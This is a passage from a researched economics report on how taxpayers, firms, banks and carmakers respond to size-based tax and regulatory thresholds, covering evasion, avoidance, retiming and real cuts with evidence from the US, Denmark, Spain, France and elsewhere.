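Under the model's assumptions, adjusters are the group closest to the threshold in size, followed by ghosts, cheats and full payers. Adjusters come first because they lose only their sales above the threshold, while ghosts lose a fraction of their whole income by hiding. Suppose the threshold is $100,000 and hiding wastes 20% of a firm's income. A firm that could sell $110,000 loses $10,000 by adjusting and $22,000 by hiding. At $125,000 both options cost $25,000, and above that a firm loses less by hiding.

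Real businesses would not sort themselves so neatly, because firms of the same size have different costs and scruples. Kanbur and Keen know of no evidence that identifies all the groups around a single tax. Their model also excludes the legal option of splitting a business in two, to keep the analysis manageable.

A worked example can add that option. All its numbers are invented. A rule imposes a compliance cost of 10 (in thousands of dollars, say) on every firm above a size threshold. Without the rule, a firm would exceed the threshold by d per cent. It can respond in four ways:

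- A real cut down to the threshold costs 0.05d².
- Legal avoidance, such as setting up a second company, costs 3 + 0.1d. The 3 pays for the lawyers, and the rest is the inconvenience of running a divided business.
- Evasion costs 8 + 0.02d. The 8 is a 20% chance of detection multiplied by a penalty of 40, which includes the compliance cost that the firm must then pay after all. The rest is the cost of concealment.
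- Compliance costs 10.

The cost of a real cut rises with the square of d because the firm starts at its most profitable size. The last few employees or units of output bring in little more than they cost, so losing them barely reduces profit. Deeper cuts remove employees or output that contribute more.

| Planned size above the threshold | Real cut | Avoidance | Evasion | Compliance | Cheapest |
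|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 10 | Real cut |
| 30% | 45 | 6 | 8.6 | 10 | Avoidance |
| 80% | 320 | 11 | 9.6 | 10 | Evasion |
| 120% | 720 | 15 | 10.4 | 10 | Compliance |

A real cut is the cheapest response for firms up to about 8.8% over the threshold. Avoidance is cheapest from there to 62.5%, evasion from 62.5% to 100%, and compliance beyond that. Reporting therefore doesn't always move before real activity. Firms just over the threshold cut real activity first, because avoidance would mean paying the full fee for a second company to remove an excess of only 5%, for example. For the same reason, a developer planning a training run slightly above a compute threshold might train a slightly smaller model.

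Slemrod's ranking of responses by size can still hold in this example. Suppose firms are spread evenly between 0% and 100% above the threshold. About 9% of them make a real cut, 54% avoid and 37.5% evade. But the firms that make real cuts are the ones closest to the threshold, so they have the least to remove. Their cuts make up less than 1% of the total reduction in reported size, and avoidance and evasion make up the rest.

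This share depends heavily on how far above the threshold the firms are. If the number of firms falls steadily with size and the average firm is only 10% above the threshold, about 59% make a real cut, but these cuts make up about 22% of the total reduction. The response would therefore look mostly real if officials counted firms, but mostly like a change in reporting if they added up the missing activity.

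The early real cuts also depend on the fixed cost of the alternatives. If avoidance had no fixed cost, only firms up to 2% above the threshold would make real cuts. Where firms can choose a more favourable definition at no cost, almost none would shrink.

The example leaves out retiming because a permanent size threshold has no date that a firm could move its activity before or after. Where there is such a date, retiming can cost very little. Investors who sold shares just before the 1987 rise in capital gains tax gave up little except the chance to hold the shares a few weeks longer and pay the tax a year later.

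### Closing one route can open another

Suppose the government makes avoidance harder, for instance by counting companies under common ownership as one, which raises its fixed cost from 3 to 12. Avoidance then always costs more than compliance, so no firm uses it, but none of the former avoiders switches to compliance. Firms up to about 12.9% above the threshold make real cuts, and for those from there to 100% above it, evasion is cheapest. If the firms are evenly spread, the share that evades rises from 37.5% to about 87%.

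If the government also raises the chance of detection to 50%, the expected penalty rises from 8 to 20, and evasion disappears too. Firms up to about 14.1% above the threshold cut their real activity, and the rest comply.

| Policy | Real cut | Avoidance | Evasion | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Up to 8.8% | 8.8% to 62.5% | 62.5% to 100% | Above 100% |
| Avoidance expensive | Up to 12.9% | None | 12.9% to 100% | Above 100% |
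| Detection at 50% | Up to 8.8% | 8.8% to 70% | None | Above 70% |
| Both | Up to 14.1% | None | None | Above 14.1% |

More enforcement alone works fairly well here. Some evaders turn to avoidance, but all those more than 70% above the threshold comply. A 25% detection rate would be enough to produce this result, because the expected penalty would then equal the cost of compliance. The change would be less sudden in practice, since the example assumes that all firms have the same costs and care only about the average outcome.

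Firms also cut real activity the most when both routes are closed. That is a drawback for a labour law, because firms employ fewer people than they otherwise would. For a safety rule, these cuts may be part of the purpose, if a smaller plant or model is less dangerous.

Vietnam's Labour Code of 2012 may be a real case of one response replacing another. It sharply raised the penalty for breaking existing labour rules at firms with at least ten paid employees on formal contracts. In Naugler's (2026) model, such a firm can respond without complying, either by replacing contracted employees with workers outside the regulations or by putting only some of its staff on formal contracts. A higher penalty meant to improve working conditions could therefore leave more people without a contract.

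Naugler found no bunching just below ten formal employees, which is evidence against a large shift off formal contracts by firms that wanted to stop at nine. It doesn't rule out the shift altogether, because a firm that moved most of its staff would end up well below nine, where a test for bunching would miss it.

### The size of the response is partly a policy choice

The tax evidence supports the broader point that responses depend on the rules as well as on people's preferences. Kopczuk (2004), in *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, used American tax returns from 1979 to 1990 to test whether people react more strongly to tax rates when they have more deductions available. He measured this by the share of a taxpayer's income that deductions and similar adjustments removed from tax, and looked at how reported income changed over three-year periods. For married taxpayers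 he estimated

elasticity of reported income = 0.086 + 0.942 × deductible share

The 0.086 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a couple with no deductions would hardly react to a change in their tax rate. A couple who could deduct 30% of their income would have an elasticity of about 0.37.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered the average deductible share from 12% to 7.3%. Kopczuk estimates that this reduced the elasticity from 0.199 to 0.155, with no change in anyone's preferences. He also calculated that the social cost of raising another dollar of revenue fell from about $1.057 to $1.036. Lower tax rates and the broader tax base each accounted for roughly half of this fall.

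The formula may also explain why the rich seem more sensitive to tax, since the law gives them more to deduct. Using the average deductions in each group, Kopczuk put the elasticity at 0.157 for married taxpayers with incomes below $30,000 and 0.285 for those above $100,000. If deductions are the reason, a government that is reluctant to tax the rich heavily because they respond strongly could weaken that response by limiting deductions.

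These estimates have several weaknesses. The results for single people varied widely between groups, and Kopczuk set them aside. He needed several tax changes to find the effect, which was not statistically significant with the 1981 or 1986 reform alone. His data excluded corporate tax returns, so he could not see income that moved between the personal and corporate taxes.

The results also do not show that the extra response was a change in reporting. Kopczuk measured income before deductions, so a couple who only claimed more deductions would not have changed the income he measured. He suggests that tax relief on spending such as medical care or charitable gifts may lead people to work less, which would be a real response. His evidence that policy affects the size of the response is therefore stronger than any evidence about whether the response was real or a change in reporting.

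Newer research links enforcement more directly to the response. In his 2025 essay, Kopczuk cites studies of property taxes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and import tariffs in India, which both found that enforcement changed how strongly people reacted to the tax rate. He also describes a model he developed with Slemrod in which the government chooses the tax base as well as the rate. A government that treats the base as fixed may see a large measured elasticity as a reason to redistribute less, but if it can lower the elasticity by broadening the base, it may do better to redistribute more.

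The height of a threshold is another such choice. In Kanbur and Keen's model, a small increase in the threshold turns some ghosts into adjusters. With the threshold at $100,000 and hiding costs of 20%, firms that could sell up to $125,000 adjust. With the threshold at $110,000, this limit rises to $137,500, because firms give up fewer sales to get below the threshold. The government loses no revenue, since neither the ghosts nor the adjusters were paying. The firms that had held their sales at $100,000 can also produce more. Kanbur and Keen conclude that the government should keep raising the threshold until no ghosts remain.

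They judge the threshold by output, revenue and the costs of running the tax. A regulator would also have to count the harm its rule prevents. A higher threshold might persuade some firms to stop lying about their size, but it would let every firm between the old threshold and the new one operate without the safeguards.

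## How much of the response at tax thresholds is only on paper?

At the tax thresholds economists have studied most closely, much of the response is on paper. People and firms change what they report, or the year they report it in, more than they change their work or production. Few studies can estimate what percentage of the response is only on paper, because that takes information beyond the tax return, such as an audit or a record of what the firm bought.

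### Why the self-employed bunch and employees do not

The Earned Income Tax Credit is a payment that the US government makes through the tax system to people in low-paid work, mostly parents. The credit grows with earnings up to a certain level, stays flat over a range and then shrinks. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found clear bunching around the level where the credit stops growing among the self-employed, but none among employees, who faced the same kink.

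Self-employed people can usually choose their hours more freely than employees, so a real response could explain part of the difference. But they also have more choice about what to report, because employers report each worker's pay to the tax authority, while most of a plumber's customers don't report what they paid. Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the pattern.

Evasion here can mean reporting too much income. Suppose the credit adds 40 cents for every dollar earned up to $10,000 and then stays flat. A self-employed parent who earned $8,000 but reports $10,000 gains $800 in credit and owes about $280 more in social security and Medicare taxes. A parent who earned $12,000 but reports $10,000 still gets the full credit and owes about $280 less in those taxes. Both do best by reporting exactly $10,000.

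Comparisons between data sets in which people have different reasons to misreport also suggest that the bunching comes mainly from false reporting, and that the self-employed change their actual work about as much as employees do.

The only other kink with bunching was the income at which people begin to owe income tax. In an earlier version of the paper, Saez (1999) found that the bunching was stronger among taxpayers who itemised (listed their deductions one by one). Itemising gave them another way to adjust their taxable income, but a change in deductions can reflect a real change, such as a larger gift to charity, or only a change in reporting.

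People may have misreported their income at other kinks even though they didn't bunch there. Each extra dollar reported is taxed both below and above an ordinary bracket threshold, only at different rates. Someone willing to hide income therefore has little reason to stop hiding it exactly at the threshold, unlike the two parents who both do best by reporting $10,000.

### What third-party reporting changes

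The employer's wage report is an example of third-party reporting, in which someone other than the taxpayer sends information to the tax authority. Slemrod and Yitzhaki report that, according to intensive audits of 1988 US returns, Americans had declared 99.5% of their wages and salaries but only 41.4% of their self-employment income.

Third-party reporting may not explain the whole gap, since people who want to hide income may choose to work for themselves. But compliance shows similar differences from line to line within a tax return. Slemrod and Yitzhaki describe a 1989 study in which Klepper and Nagin found that compliance on each line depended on how easily the tax authority could trace the item, how easily the taxpayer could deny it, and how ambiguous it was. Klepper and Nagin also found that people who cheated more on one line had less reason to cheat on another, because a second false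 figure could draw attention to the first.

An experiment in Minnesota isolated changes in what people reported from changes in what they earned. In January, the state's revenue department sent randomly chosen taxpayers a letter warning that it would audit the return they were about to file. The tax year was already over, so nobody could respond by working more or less. Low- and middle-income taxpayers who received the letter reported slightly more income than similar people who did not, and the increase was larger among those with more opportunity to evade.

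High-income taxpayers who received the letter reported less income on average. Slemrod and his colleagues suggested that these taxpayers saw an audit as a negotiation and treated the return as a low opening bid. The threat of an audit may therefore work poorly where the correct figure is open to argument.

### The Danish audits: mostly legal responses

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger experiment in Denmark, with more than 40,000 individual taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly checked the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, the researchers randomly chose people from both groups to receive letters threatening an audit.

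The auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

The audits also helped show how people responded to kinks in the tax schedule, because each audited person had two returns, the one they filed and the one the auditors corrected. If people bunch at a kink by lying, the bunch should disappear from the corrected returns. Any bunching that remains should come from legal avoidance or real changes. Kleven and colleagues found that higher tax rates increased evasion, but this effect was small compared with the legal responses.

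Any evasion the auditors missed would remain in the corrected returns and look legal. Even so, the result is good evidence that the legal response to Danish tax rates was larger than the illegal one. American studies disagree about whether higher tax rates increase or reduce evasion. Clotfelter found that higher rates strongly increased it, while Slemrod and Yitzhaki cite later work by Feinstein, who combined audits from 1982 and 1985 and found that higher rates reduced it.

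The corrected returns could not show how much of the legal response was avoidance. Daniel le Maire and Bertel Schjerning addressed this in a 2013 study of the Danish self-employed, who could leave profits in their business in a good year and withdraw them later. Suppose a higher tax rate starts at 400,000 kroner, and a business makes 500,000 one year and 300,000 the next. If the owner holds back 100,000 in the first year and withdraws it in the second, they report 400,000 in both years and avoid the higher rate. Le Maire and Schjerning attributed more than half of the bunching to such retiming. After they allowed for it, the elasticity of taxable income was only 0.14 to 0.20.

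The amount of evasion is different from the response to a tax. Someone who hides 40% of their income whatever the tax rate adds a lot to total evasion but nothing to the response. This is how Danes could evade much of the tax on self-reported income and still respond to tax rates mostly by legal means. The importance of retiming also fits Slemrod's ranking of responses by size, which puts retiming first.

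Slemrod and Yitzhaki knew of no estimate of the total US tax lost to avoidance to compare with the official estimate for evasion, but they cited indirect evidence that the loss is large. Gordon and Slemrod calculated that the US tax system of 1983 raised approximately nothing from taxing income from capital. The causes were arbitrage, such as borrowing money at tax-deductible interest to buy tax-exempt bonds, and exceptions that Congress had written into the law.

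### Spanish firms just below €6 million

In 1995 Spain set up the Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold face the same tax rates and must keep the same records. But the unit has more auditors per firm, and better qualified ones, so the risk of getting caught evading tax jumps at the threshold.

*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez 2015, published in a journal in 2018) uses the financial statements of 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. In every year from 1995 to 2007, many firms were just below the €6 million threshold. Firms that would otherwise have been in the affected range above it reported €94,000 less revenue on average, or about 1.6% less.

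That average includes many firms that did not respond. The estimates imply that about two-thirds of the firms expected just above the threshold were still there, so the firms that did respond must have lowered their revenue by more than the average. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that these firms lowered it by between €276,000 and €520,000.

To find out whether these firms sold less or only reported less, the researchers looked at the firms' reported spending on materials and wages. The two explanations predict different changes in this spending, as a share of reported revenue, when revenue passes €6 million.

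| What firms below the threshold do | Materials share above €6 million | Wage share above €6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Produce less | Higher | Higher |
| Hide revenue only | Lower | Lower |
| Hide revenue, overstate materials and understate wages | Lower | Higher |
| Observed | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

If the response were real, some firms just below the threshold would be unusually productive ones that had held back their output. They would need less material and labour for each euro of sales than ordinary firms of that size, so each input would make up a larger share of sales among firms above the threshold.

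Hiding revenue has the opposite effect. Suppose a firm sells €6.3 million, spends €4.9 million on materials (78% of revenue) and pays €0.7 million in wages (11%). If it reports only €5.95 million of sales, those shares rise to 82% and 12%. To report a wage share of 10%, it would also have to leave about €105,000 of wages unreported.

Firms could lower their taxes by hiding wages and overstating materials. Hiding a euro of wages saved 38 cents of payroll tax. The firm could no longer deduct that euro from its taxable profit, but this added only 30 to 35 cents of corporate tax. Overstating materials lowered both corporate tax and value added tax.

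These patterns rule out a purely real response, but they don't show what share of the response was false reporting. Some firms may have both sold less and reported falsely. The pattern could also arise if firms with many employees found it harder to evade and so rarely stayed below the threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this explanation because firms in sectors with larger workforces did not bunch less. But that only compares sectors. Within a sector, firms with more employees could still have found it harder to evade.

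Bunching also leaves out much of the paper response. Reported taxable profit was about 5% of revenue below the threshold and 6% above it, even for firms far from €6 million. A firm with €4 million of revenue faces less scrutiny without having to hold its revenue down. If the whole gap reflects false reporting, a firm just below €6 million hides about €60,000 of profit a year, which saves it roughly €20,000 in corporate tax.

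Spanish firms did not bunch at every threshold. Small firms paid a corporate tax rate 5 percentage points lower, and the government moved the revenue limit for this rate several times, from €1.5 million in 1995 to €8 million in 2007. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at any of these limits. The lower rate would save a firm with €6 million of revenue and a 5% profit margin at most €15,000 a year. They conclude that many firms minded the closer monitoring more than the higher tax rate.

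This may be partly because revenue is harder to manipulate than profit. British companies do bunch at kinks in the corporate tax schedule, with elasticities between 0.13 and 0.56, but those kinks depend on taxable profit. A company can lower its taxable profit by claiming more expenses or moving them to an earlier year, even if the tax authority knows exactly how much it sold.

### Splitting a company in two

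Some of the Spanish bunching may be legal avoidance. Spain's tax agency has documented firms that created a second company and moved part of their business into it. The test based on materials and wages can't identify this, because both companies may report all their revenue and costs truthfully.

The evidence of splitting is clearer in Japan, which favoured small firms when it introduced value added tax in 1989. *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2009) studied the incentive this gave a large firm to "masquerade" as many small ones by turning each part of its business into a separate company.

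After the tax began, corporations clustered just below the limit. In an earlier version of the paper, Onji described the splitting as pervasive and quick, but estimated that it caused only 3.4% of the government's revenue loss from the favourable treatment. Most of the loss therefore came from firms that qualified without splitting.

Jarkko Harju, Tuomas Matikka and Timo Rauhanen concluded in 2019 that small businesses in Finland stayed below the threshold for value added tax mainly because of compliance costs, such as the extra paperwork, rather than the tax they would owe. This doesn't explain how the firms stayed below it, since an owner who dislikes paperwork could turn customers away or leave some sales off the books.

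### Better records can move the false figure

Third-party information is useful only if the tax authority follows it up. When a Spanish manufacturer sells parts to another firm, the buyer records the purchase to claim a tax credit. If the manufacturer hides the sale, the two firms' reports don't match. A restaurant customer has no reason to keep the receipt, so the restaurant can hide the sale without creating a mismatch.

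Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that firms with easily traceable sales bunched more than other firms, although they might be expected to bunch less because they could hide less. In sectors that made less than 10% of their sales to consumers, such as metal manufacturing and transport, firms in the affected range lowered their reported revenue by an average of €110,000 to €150,000. The average was €60,000 to €70,000 for retailers, restaurants and hotels, which made more than 80% of their sales to consumers.

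The authority's computers checked for mismatches on both sides of the €6 million threshold, but the large-firm unit had more auditors to investigate them. Crossing the threshold therefore increased the risk of being caught more for a manufacturer than for a restaurant, whose hidden sales even a skilled auditor might not find. Restaurants may still have evaded more tax in total. Good records discourage evasion when auditors use them, so they also give firms more reason to stay below a threshold where auditors start to pay closer attention.

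Firms can also change the costs they report instead of their revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite research by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, who found that firms in Ecuador shifted their evasion to items that were harder to check, such as costs, when third-party reports made it harder to hide revenue. In the United States, Slemrod and colleagues found that small businesses reacted to new reports of their credit card sales by claiming more expenses, which left their taxable income almost unchanged.

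India made a similar change nationwide in July 2017, when it replaced many indirect taxes with a single Goods and Services Tax. The new system increased third-party reporting and created a threshold at which enforcement became stricter. *Impact of Third-party Reporting on Corporate Tax Evasion* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2025) found that firms then reported higher revenues and higher costs.

Some of this change was real. An earlier version, *Impact of the GST on Corporate Tax Evasion* (2022), attributed the increases partly to better compliance and partly to greater efficiency. A firm that grows because the tax system has become simpler also sells and buys more. To isolate false reporting, the researchers looked for fraud in firms' financial statements and found that firms understated their revenue less after the reform.

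### Is evasion higher in poorer countries?

Tax evasion is probably more common in developing countries, although the available figures are old and not fully comparable. Slemrod and Yitzhaki cite an estimate that Jamaica failed to collect 46% of its income tax in 1983, compared with about 17% in the United States, but the Jamaican figure includes legal avoidance. They also cite a 1984 review that found it was not uncommon for developing countries to lose half or more of their potential income tax.

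Much of the difference may come from the kinds of income people have. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) note that in both Italy and Denmark, people may fail to declare more than 40% of the income that third parties do not report. Denmark has little evasion overall because this type of income is a small part of the total.

The share of income that goes unreported depends heavily on how much of a country's income comes from wages. Suppose people report wages and self-employment income at the US rates for 1988. If wages make up 90% of income and self-employment the other 10%, about 6% of all income goes unreported. If wages make up 40% and self-employment 60%, the figure is about 35%. Poorer countries tend to have more small traders and farmers and fewer large employers, so their tax authorities receive fewer wage reports.

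These figures measure unpaid tax as a whole, not the response to a threshold. The share of bunching that is illegal is probably larger in poorer countries than in richer ones, but we can't confirm this from national totals. A new threshold may change little where most firms were already hiding their sales.

### Real responses that bunching can miss

Bunching is better at detecting paper responses than real ones. A self-employed person can report exactly the income that is most favourable, but few employees can choose their annual pay to the dollar. A manufacturer may have to accept or refuse a €300,000 order whole, so even a firm that deliberately sells less may finish well below the threshold. Some real responses are therefore too spread out to form a visible peak.

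Saez and colleagues note that research on benefits for people with low incomes has found significant effects on work. These effects need not appear as bunching. If a tax credit persuades a hundred parents to take jobs, one might earn $7,000 a year and another $23,000, depending on the hours their employers offer, so there could be no peak at any one income. A hundred self-employed people who invented a few thousand dollars of income to reach the kink would be easy to see in the same tax records.

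## Does the same order appear in regulation outside taxation?

Only part of Slemrod's ranking clearly carries over to other kinds of regulation. Large banks shrink their balance sheets at the end of the year, when regulators measure them, which fits his finding that timing responds most. The evidence on relabelling and real activity is more mixed. Carmakers respond both by improving their cars very slightly and by preparing them for the test, and economists disagree about whether French employers limit how many people they employ or only how many they declare.

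### Banks that shrink in December

A bank's capital is its funding from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators require global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could threaten the whole financial system, to hold extra capital, called a surcharge. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, explain that the surcharge increases with a bank's score on indicators including its size, links to other financial firms and derivatives. The surcharge rises in steps, so each boundary between two "buckets" is a notch. If the surcharge rises by half a percentage point, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets must hold another $5 billion of capital.

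Banks report the data only as of the end of the business year (Naylor, 2024). A bank can therefore lower its requirement by being smaller on that day, known as window dressing.

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end and so reduced their surcharges. The cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. In a worldwide sample, Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found that G-SIBs reduced the relevant exposures by about twice as much as other banks did, and reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest among banks close to a bucket boundary or already subject to a high surcharge. Other banks also shrink at year-end, so perhaps half of the G-SIBs' reduction has causes other than the surcharge.

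Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, found that some banks in the European Union could lower their surcharge or avoid designation as a G-SIB by briefly cutting back at year-end. These banks mainly reduced derivatives and their lending to and borrowing from other financial firms. Huw Jones of Reuters reported the paper's estimate that, without the year-end dip, three more banks would have been designated and ten would have been in a higher surcharge bucket in at least one year.

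American banks rely heavily on one indicator, over-the-counter derivatives. In the data that the Federal Reserve published with Berry and colleagues' note, this indicator fell by 13.4% at G-SIBs in the fourth quarter, while total exposures, the measure of size, fell by a statistically insignificant 0.8%. The derivatives indicator counts notional amounts, the sums on which two parties calculate the payments they owe each other. If a bank cancels a $100 million interest rate swap and a second one that exactly offsets it, the indicator falls by $200 million, but the bank's exposure to interest rates stays the same. The bank does then depend on fewer counterparties, but a 13.4% fall in notional amounts could still mean a much smaller fall in risk.

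The international score also depends on what other banks do, because it compares each bank's activity with the total. If five banks each have 100 units of derivatives, each has a 20% share. If one of them cuts to 80 on the reporting date, its share falls to 16.7% and the others' shares rise to 20.8%. Naylor warns that window dressing by only a few banks can therefore change the capital requirements of all the banks.

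The separate American method has a different problem because its parameters are fixed. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, published by an industry body, Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue that American surcharges have risen because the economy has grown, even though the banks have not become more systemically important. They consider the Federal Reserve's proposed revision of March 2026 only a partial remedy.

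Window dressing closely resembles retiming. The bank moves activity across a date, but the date is when the regulator takes a measurement rather than when the rules change. The bank really is smaller that day, so its report is true and this is avoidance, not evasion. It can still have real side effects. Behn and his co-authors warn in the 2022 journal version of *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* that markets may work less well when banks withdraw some services at year-end.

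Some responses to the surcharge last longer. Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2019), in *GSIB Surcharges and Bank Lending*, used supervisory data on American corporate loans and found that banks with higher surcharges promised less credit to firms than banks outside the G-SIB group did. The firms' total borrowing did not fall, because they switched to less affected banks. This was a real response by the G-SIBs, though across the economy it mostly moved loans from one lender to another. A regulator may want that if it aims to make the largest banks less important.

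Favara and colleagues also found that G-SIBs lowered their estimates of how risky their borrowers were. This could be a reporting response, since lower risk estimates generally reduce the capital a bank needs. All three of Slemrod's tiers may therefore be present among banks, but researchers have measured them in different units, so they cannot be ranked by size.

### Crossing an asset threshold by merger

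The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law to follow the 2008 financial crisis, also used simple thresholds based on total assets. Above $10 billion, for example, a bank lost its exemption from a cap on debit card fees, and above $50 billion it faced stricter supervision and stress tests. In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion for most purposes.

Window dressing was easier under the fee cap than under the $50 billion limit. The fee cap depends on assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank slightly above $10 billion could escape it by shrinking temporarily. The $50 billion limit used a four-quarter average, so a dip in December helped much less, and a bank near the limit had to restrain its growth for longer.

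Such a threshold can also encourage a bank to grow. Suppose crossing $10 billion costs a bank $20 million a year, and each extra billion of assets earns it $10 million. A bank just below the threshold loses money by growing to $11 billion but gains by growing to $14 billion, which it can do in one step by buying another bank. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just below $50 billion for several years, and in 2015 agreed to buy Astoria Financial, which would have taken it well past that threshold. The two banks abandoned the deal at the end of 2016.

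A merger is a real change, and the bank does not undo it in January. The rule may have helped to create a larger bank, but a count of banks just below the threshold would show only one fewer bank there.

### Cars that just qualify

American carmakers face notches in fuel economy. The Gas Guzzler Tax of 1978 charges $1,000 on a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing on one rated at 22.5. Slemrod explained in R&D World, a trade magazine, that a manufacturer may therefore re-engineer a car slightly so that it just qualifies for better treatment.

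Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found evidence that carmakers adjusted fuel economy ratings precisely enough to land on the favourable side of the limits, both for the tax and for the fuel economy labels the government requires on new cars. The labels create notches without any tax, since a small improvement can raise the rounded figure by a whole mile per gallon and make the car more attractive to buyers.

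If the manufacturer fits tyres that roll more easily, for example, the car really does use less fuel, but only slightly. Over 150,000 miles, a car that does 22.5 miles per gallon uses about 30 gallons less than one that does 22.4, yet the manufacturer avoids $1,000 of tax. A real response can therefore do little to serve the rule's purpose.

European carmakers went further and changed the measurement itself. The EU regulates the average carbon emissions of the cars each manufacturer sells, using ratings from a laboratory test. A manufacturer can lower a rating by building a more efficient car, or by preparing the car to perform better in the laboratory than on the road. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, call the second method gaming and find large increases in it. In the working paper, they report that it rose sharply after aggressive policy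 reforms.

Some gaming was legal avoidance, such as test preparation that used flexibility in the rules. Volkswagen's was illegal evasion. Its software, exposed in 2015, recognised an emissions test and only then fully switched on the controls for nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant.

Competition encourages gaming too. Reynaert and Sallee calculated that a corrective policy roughly triples what a firm gains from gaming when all its rivals are honest. Those rivals must pay for better engines or sell fewer large cars, while the firm that games the test can keep its costs down.

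Their most surprising result is that car buyers gain on balance, even when the ratings mislead them. Suppose a real improvement would add €500 to the cost of a car, while preparing the car for the test adds only €100. Competition may pass much of the €400 difference on to buyers. The false rating harms buyers who would otherwise have chosen a different car, but many of them were nearly indifferent between the two, so they lose little. Reynaert and Sallee found that, for a significant range of assumptions, the effect on prices was about ten times as large as the harm from mistaken choices.

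This result concerns buyers, whereas the rule exists to reduce emissions. A car whose emissions fall only in laboratory tests emits as much on the road as before. If gaming the tests makes cars cheaper, partly because manufacturers save on pollution control, people may also buy more of them.

### French firms with 49 employees

Some French firms under-report their headcount, like the 52-person firm that reports 49 employees. At 50 employees, a French firm must hold elections for a works council, which represents staff, and set up a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. Tax records show a peak in the number of firms with 48 or 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

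Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, concluded that firms were staying small. In many countries, the number of firms falls with size along a power law, which is a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. In French manufacturing, the line breaks at 50 employees, with more firms just below the threshold than the power law implies and fewer just above it. From about 59 employees, the line continues with a similar slope but at a lower level.

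Garicano and colleagues explain the break with a model in which better managers run larger firms. Some managers who would have employed slightly more than 50 people stop at 49. Those who go well past 50 also hire fewer people than they otherwise would, because the rules make every employee more expensive, which lowers the rest of the line. From the size of the drop, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour.

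They put the total cost at 3.4% of GDP. This assumes that the minimum wage and strong unions let French wages adjust by only 70% as much as they would in a flexible market, so some people lose their jobs. With fully flexible wages, the cost falls to 1.3% of GDP. Almost all of that is the cost of complying with the rules, and lost output is only 0.02% of GDP.

The answer depends on whether firms report their number of employees accurately on the tax form. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked the reported numbers against social security records, which contain an entry for each employee. When they counted the employees in these records using the tax form's definition, the peak at 49 and the drop at 50 both disappeared.

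The two figures often differed for innocent reasons. Even among firms with 30 or 40 employees, which had nothing to gain at this threshold, about half declared fewer people than the records showed. But the share rose to about 70% near 50 employees, and firms with 50 employees or slightly more were unusually likely to declare exactly 49. This pattern was weaker but still visible among firms more than 20 employees above the threshold.

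Random errors in the social security records could not easily produce this. If many firms really had 49 employees and the errors were random, the records would show some of them with 48, creating a matching peak of firms that seemed to declare one employee too many. Askenazy and colleagues found no such peak.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much. They argued that workers are hard to hide because they have contracts and pension rights, and that France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with at least ten employees. But the firms in question registered each worker with social security and understated only the total on their tax form, so they did not need to hide anyone. The inspectors looked for undeclared workers, and Askenazy and colleagues found no sign in thousands of pages of inspection reports that inspectors also checked firms'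 size. The total on the tax form did not generally affect the tax owed, so there was almost no penalty for a false figure.

Under-reporting its headcount helped a firm avoid a works council, even though the law used a different headcount, based on hours worked, to decide which firms needed one. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared headcount of 50, but did not jump where the hours-based count reached 50. Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude in a policy brief, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, that many companies deliberately under-report to get around their obligations.

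The likely reason is that unions and employees could see the declared figure but could not calculate the legal one. The calculation required details of every contract, which only an auditor appointed by a works council could demand. Staff without a council therefore could not prove that they were entitled to one. In one case, workers sued in 2009 over profit-sharing that their employer had refused for 2005. Two auditors' headcounts differed by fractions of an employee, such as 50.31 against 49.98 for November 2004. France's highest civil court settled the matter in 2017.

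Garicano and colleagues also pointed to signs of real change. Investment per worker rose just below the threshold, and annual hours per worker increased by about 3.6%, as if firms were using machines and overtime to avoid hiring. But firms that under-report their headcount can produce the same signs if researchers divide total investment and hours by the declared number of workers. A firm with 51 employees that declares 49 appears to get 4% more hours from each of them, and may look more productive for the same reason.

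They had also tried social security data and reported similar estimates of the cost, although the jump at 50 was less clear. One of their measures, the official count of full-time equivalents, left out almost a quarter of jobs. Askenazy and colleagues instead rebuilt the headcount from individual jobs, so their comparison with the tax form is more direct. They provide strong evidence that much of the peak consists of false figures.

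### What the false figures do to the cost estimate

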